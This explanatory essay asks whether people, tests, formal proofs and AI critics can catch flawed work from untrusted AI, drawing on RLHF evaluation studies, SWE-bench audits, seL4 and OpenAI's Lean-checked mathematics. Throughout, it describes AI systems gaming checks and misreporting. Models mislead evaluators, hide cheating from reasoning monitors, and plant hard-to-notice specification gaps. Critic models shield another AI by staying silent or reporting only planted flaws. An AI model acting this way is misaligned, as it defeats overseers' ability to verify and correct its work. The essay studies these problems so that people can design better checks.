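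Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the work came from before or after training. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
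|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scoring | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. With task-specific scoring, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They don't seem to have tried less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both times, so harder material doesn't explain the rise. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones fooled people much less often.

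A rise in the false acceptance rate from 30% to 48% matters less than a large rise in the share of submissions that are bad. If the false rejection rate is 10%, the higher false acceptance rate increases the bad share of accepted work from 1.7% to 2.7% when 5% of submissions are bad, and from 25% to about 35% when half are. A scheming AI could both submit more bad work and raise the false acceptance rate by making that work harder to recognise.

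Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. In the question task, the scoring model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in roughly 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and correct answers would hardly have improved its score.

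Chandna and colleagues fixed the version with general scoring and found the opposite result. The model answered about half of the questions correctly before training and more than 70% after. They had also switched to a newer model and changed its instructions, so giving the scoring model the whole passage may not account for all of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two versions. The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the scoring model's information, because real reviewers often don't have time to read a long source.

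This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary training misleads people as much as the table suggests. It is less reassuring for someone checking an untrusted AI, because the evaluators accepted much more bad work from a model trained against a check that couldn't distinguish correct work from incorrect work. People judging very difficult work may have no better check to train the AI against.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support for this worry. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave their top rating to more than 80% of its answers, far more than before. But on one of the paper's benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language measured also became more common. These results don't provide a false acceptance rate, because an answer can contain misleading language and still be correct.

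### Can checkers compensate?

Thoroughly checking a random sample is a good way to find out how much bad work is getting through. A checker whose accepted work was 75% bad would almost certainly find a bad piece within four thorough checks. If she examined 300 randomly chosen pieces and found nothing wrong, she could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the accepted work was bad. But her sample would probably miss a single planted flaw among thousands of pieces.

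The deep check also has to catch flaws that the ordinary check missed. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's outputs may be misled in the same way as the original evaluators. Giving the deep checks to people with different knowledge and much more time would help, but would make each check expensive.

Rejecting anything the reviewer can't understand helps only if it removes a larger proportion of the bad work than of the good. If it halves the amount of each that she accepts, the bad share of accepted work stays the same. Suppose it cuts her false acceptance rate from 30% to 2% but raises her false rejection rate from 10% to 60%. When 90% of submissions are bad, the bad share of accepted work falls from 75% to 31%. When only 5% are bad, it falls from 1.7% to about 0.3%, but out of 1,000 submissions she now accepts 380 of the 950 good ones instead of 855. Losing that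 much good work may be acceptable for critical software, but a bad share of 31% would still be far too high.

Penalties could limit repeated attempts more effectively. If one rejection disqualified an AI, the AI with 20 variants would succeed only if its first attempt passed, so its chance would fall from 64% to 5%. But this rule would also exclude most good AIs. If the check wrongly rejected 10% of good work, an AI that submitted 20 good pieces would have only a 12% chance of passing every time. It makes more sense to penalize faults that someone has proved, for example with an input that triggers them, though even a proven fault might be an honest mistake. A reviewer who finds nine serious flaws in a patch should probably reject the whole patch, because a tenth may remain, whether or not anyone planted it.

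A company that sells AI inspectors can lose customers if its products pass bad work, but an AI that needs to succeed only once may not care what happens afterwards. Developers can train the AI to avoid the faults they detect, but this selects for faults they don't detect. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning kept cheating but hid it. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some checks out of training, so that the AI doesn't practice passing them. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* similarly recommends separating the feedback that guides an AI's improvement from its final evaluation.

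Another option is to use untrusted AIs only where people can tolerate a missed flaw. In the example with 5% bad work, the checker accepts 57 good pieces for every bad one. Ignoring the cost of checking, the accepted work is worth using unless a bad piece does more than 57 times as much harm as a good piece does good. When 90% of the work is bad, she accepts three bad pieces for every good one, so the accepted work is worth using only if a bad piece does less than a third as much harm as a good piece does good.

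Stroebl and colleagues found that this balance also limits how many attempts to allow. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When they assumed the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

When an AI is looking for vulnerabilities, missing a flaw in its work is often tolerable. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one report, maintainers can still fix the real vulnerabilities described in the others. Missing a flaw is much less tolerable in a patch for widely used software or in a verdict that an AI system is safe to release.

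## Can tests, proofs and AI assistants make up for weak human judgement?

Tests, proofs and AI assistants can make up for some weak human judgement, but each leaves people something else to judge. An engineer who runs tests on a patch doesn't have to follow every line of it, but she has to decide whether the tests check the right things. If she has a machine-checked proof, she doesn't have to read the proof, but she still has to judge the statement it proves. If she asks a second AI to look for faults, she has to decide what to conclude when it finds none.

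### Tests that reject good work

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one somebody expected. Two obvious tests for the original bank program check that withdrawing 30 dollars from a balance of 100 leaves 70, and that trying to withdraw 200 leaves the balance at 100. The program passes both, even though a customer can withdraw −50 dollars and gain 50. A test can also fail a correct program, for example if it looks for a function named `take_out` and the program's function is named `withdraw`.

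OpenAI found many tests that reject correct solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. The problems come from open-source projects. The AI reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change is right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

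One of the faulty problems comes from a project called pylint. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails. Another comes from a change in which programmers fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out 362 problems.

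People had already checked these tests carefully. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove tests like these, and it kept 500. Judging a test is hard because the reviewer has to imagine all the other reasonable ways to solve the problem.

Tests that reject good work waste effort, but they don't let flaws through. They also give an advantage to an AI that knows what they check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the problem description didn't. It apparently remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A competent programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed the tests.

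### Tests that accept bad work

OpenAI's first audit was a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, because it covered problems that o3 often failed, and o3 would usually pass a problem whose test accepts almost anything.

OpenAI had recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and in July it published an audit of that too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. In about 69 of the problems (9.4%), the fault engineers named most often was low coverage, which means that an incomplete solution can pass. The true number may be higher, because the engineers examined only the 286 problems that an automated filter had flagged.

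METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They reviewed the changes as they would in real life, without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. So they fairly often disagreed with earlier decisions about the same code, much as the restaurant inspectors disagreed with each other.

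METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR counted that as 50%. Even so, it found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers turned some of the changes down because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that half of the changes were faulty. But they judged that others failed to solve the problem or broke something else, which the tests were supposed to catch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each AI had only one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models might also do better.

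The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work in only one of the 27. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit because the two measured different things. A test that would reject some correct solutions still gives the right result when the submitted solution is wrong. OpenAI also chose problems where faulty tests were especially likely. With only 27 problems, METR's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

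Most of this evidence concerns ordinary programming, and tests are probably a weaker check on security. Attackers look for inputs that the programmers didn't think of and so are unlikely to have tested. The programmers can add a test whenever somebody shows them a bad program that passes, but they still won't know how many more tests they need.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

A proof can cover every input at once, as the short argument about the repaired bank program did. But if an AI writes its argument in English, a reader has to check it and may be fooled. In formal verification, a program called a proof checker, rather than a reader, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

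Someone first writes the claim in a formal language. For the bank program, it might be that a successful withdrawal always leaves less money than before, but never less than zero. The AI then supplies a list of steps, roughly like this:

```
1. amount > 0                    given
2. amount <= balance             given
3. balance - amount < balance    from 1
4. balance - amount >= 0         from 2
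```

The checker goes through the lines in order and accepts each one only if it is a permitted starting point or follows from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list. Line 3 passes because subtracting a positive number always gives a smaller one. If the AI added a line claiming that the customer always has at least 10 dollars left, no rule would produce it, and the checker would reject the proof. If every line passes, the checker confirms that the proof establishes the original claim.

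Checking a proof doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. Even if the AI submits a million lines in a deliberately confusing order, the checker applies the same simple rules to each line. Repeated attempts don't help the AI much either. If a reviewer passes 5% of bad work, an AI that submits 20 bad patches has a good chance of getting one through, but 20 invalid proofs should all fail.

Proofs might not make up for weak human judgement if the program that checks them has a bug. Designers therefore try to keep the part of the checker that people must trust small enough to examine closely. They can also run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

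The best-known example in security is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow its specification. The seL4 team has since proved that the specification itself prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission, if the system is set up correctly. For some processors, the team has also proved that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that produced it.

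The project reports that nobody has found a case since 2009 in which the verified code failed to follow its specification, despite constant testing and years of use. That would be an unusually good record for about 10,000 lines of code. Some outside evidence also suggests that such proofs work. Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, produce wrong code. They found no errors in its middle stages, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

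### Where a proof stops

*What the Proofs Assume* gives a short, specific list of the assumptions behind the seL4 kernel's proofs. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper state. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so a program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

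The seL4 developers have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. An AI that wanted to weaken the system would presumably look there too, and it could put a flaw in the start-up code without causing any proof to fail. But people would at least know which code to check. At 160 lines an hour, an expert could read the 1,540 unverified lines in about ten hours, compared with more than 60 for the verified code. Low-level code is probably slower to read, though.

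The seL4 project regards a mistake in the proof checker as much less likely than a false assumption. This seems right when the proof's authors are honest, but less certain when a very capable AI is looking for a mistake in the checker, since the AI needs only one.

Proofs are much less useful for enforcing standards, because most rules for AI developers concern the physical world. An AI could prove that a logging program records every training run on the computers where it is installed, but not that the developer has no other computers.

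### Does the specification say what people meant?

Suppose a company wants a server that keeps private files private. Each file has a list of the people who may read it, and an engineer writes this specification:

For every user *u* and file *f*, if *u* can open *f*, then *u* is on *f*'s list.

An AI returns a program with a valid proof. The specification says that nobody missing from a list can open a file, and the program meets it by never opening any file for anybody.

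The engineer notices the problem within a minute and adds the reverse condition, that if *u* is on *f*'s list, then *u* can open *f*. The AI's next program meets both conditions, but it also lets any user add themselves to any list. The proof is valid again, and this time the program works normally when the engineer tries it, so she may not learn of the gap until a stranger reads the company's files.

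An AI could leave this gap through carelessness, or a scheming AI could leave it deliberately because it is hard to notice. The risk is greater if the AI also writes the specification, because an engineer who writes her own may still forget something but won't deliberately hide the omission.

How much work this saves depends on how long and clear the specification is. Wentworth expected that specifying an app precisely enough would take at least as much effort as writing it. A kernel is a better candidate because many programs rely on it for years, which justifies spending a lot of time on its specification. Even so, the seL4 kernel's developers test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended, not just what they specified.

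### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians have an easier time with specifications because they already state their claims precisely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, mostly written by a model it hadn't released. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For the rest, readers had to judge the written argument.

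A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so presumably nobody had formalised that argument correctly. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

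Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the audit found the error, OpenAI published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them.

Three withdrawals in a day aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because few people can have read much of the collection in that time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the proofs contained errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

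Experts found the unchecked manuscripts hard to read. One mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant and that only one had a formal proof.

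Earlier in the year, an experiment called First Proof had tested AIs on research mathematics. Several solutions looked credible at first, but experts quickly began to question them, and Scientific American reported that proper vetting would take days.

The manuscripts were also selected from a larger set of attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose an AI attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes a wrong proof for each of the others. A check that passes all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones would let through 74 wrong proofs, so about 20% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A proof checker that works properly would pass none of the wrong ones, however many failed attempts there were.

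But Lean checks the Lean version of a proof, which may differ from the manuscript. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean version often requires stricter conditions than OpenAI's paper does. In one lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, OpenAI's paper claims more than Lean has checked.

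Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. Both could be right. To accept the main result, a mathematician needs to read only the final statement in Lean and the definitions it uses, but anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper has to check it separately. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies the same principle to individual proof steps, treating a Lean result as strong evidence only if the Lean statement faithfully expresses the original step.

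This comparison matters more when the same AI writes both versions. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, a single model found the arguments and then wrote the Lean proofs. The proofs are no weaker for that, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote them, but people can't rely on a second author to have noticed a mistranslation.

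People can't do any of this without the AI's output. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else could judge the claim only by what they knew about OpenAI, its model and the committee.

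### Critics and debates

Many properties that people care about have no formal specification, so another option is to have an AI criticise the work. In the simplest arrangement, called critique, one AI writes a patch, another points out possible faults, and a person decides which are real. This can help if confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as Leike argued is the case for bugs.

In a debate, one AI argues that the work is good, another argues that it is bad, and a person picks a winner. Suppose the first AI claims that a patch is safe because every part of the program checks a message's length before copying it. The second replies that the code at line 812 doesn't. The person then only has to determine whether line 812 checks the length, rather than understand the whole patch. If it does, the objection fails and the second AI has to find a better one.

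Debate works well if the arguments keep narrowing to questions the person can settle, and if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Both conditions seem plausible for line 812. They are less plausible for a dispute over whether a developer's safety measures are "adequate", where two capable AIs could keep producing reasonable arguments and the person might choose the one that argues better.

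An assistant can also make people less careful. In the 2022 code review experiment, 46% of the reviewers who were told to look for security problems found the password in the log. Suppose similar reviewers get an AI critic that flags the flaw 80% of the time, and they always recognise the flaw when it is flagged. If they read just as carefully when the critic flags nothing, they will find the flaw about 89% of the time. If they read less carefully and find the flaw in only 10% of the cases the critic misses, they will find it 82% of the time overall, still a large improvement on 46%.

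Now suppose the critic deliberately leaves out this flaw. The relaxed reviewers find it 10% of the time, much less often than they would without help. With reviewers like these, a critic is better than none only if it points out the flaw more than 40% of the time. A critic with a high average rate across all flaws could still fall to 40% or below on the kind that a saboteur would choose.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a little evidence on how AI-assisted review compares with human review. AI agents investigated the 286 flagged problems, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions. Separately, five engineers reviewed each problem, forming their own view before seeing any AI analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken problems, while the engineers found 249. The difference was especially large for tests that let bad work through. The agents and researcher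 judged this to be the main fault in about 30 problems, and the engineers in about 69.

The engineers weren't necessarily right about all the extra ones, since nobody had a list of correct answers. Both groups also depended on the automated filter, which had screened out the other 445 problems. Bowman similarly depended on his AI auditor when he used its scores to choose which transcripts to read.

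### Who checks the critic?

One objection to using AI critics is that it is circular. If people can't tell whether the first AI's work is good, they may not be able to judge the second AI's criticism either. And if they have an AI they can trust as a critic, they could ask it to do the original work.

The objection is strongest when the critic only gives an opinion. If it reports that a patch "appears sound", the engineer has two favourable verdicts, both from untrusted sources. But she doesn't need to trust a critic that gives her evidence she can check, such as an input that still crashes the patched program, even if the critic is a misaligned AI trying to win her trust.

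Hansen's team used an AI in roughly this way, asking ChatGPT to look for mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code and to show where each one occurred in both. Its answer about the lemma matched theirs. OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, but this hardly matters, because a mathematician who reads Lean can compare the two passages.

A critic can also use witnesses to show that tests are too weak or a specification is incomplete. It can write a bad program that passes all the tests, or one that meets both conditions in the file server's specification but lets strangers add themselves to the lists. The engineer might never have thought of this attack, but she can recognise it as soon as she sees it.

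This answers only half of the objection, since the engineer still has to work out why a critic reports no problems. There may be none, the critic may have been unable to find them, or it may be protecting the other AI. The last possibility is more worrying if the two are copies of the same model, which might share both aims and blind spots. Using critics from several developers makes it less likely that they all fail to report a problem for the same reason, although models trained on similar material may still miss similar problems.

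She can test the critic on planted flaws. Suppose it reports 90% of them, never raises false alarms, and does equally well on real flaws. If she had put the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, the critic's silence would lower it to about 2.4%. But if the critic can distinguish planted flaws from real ones, it could report only the planted ones, and its silence would then be no evidence that the work is free of real flaws.
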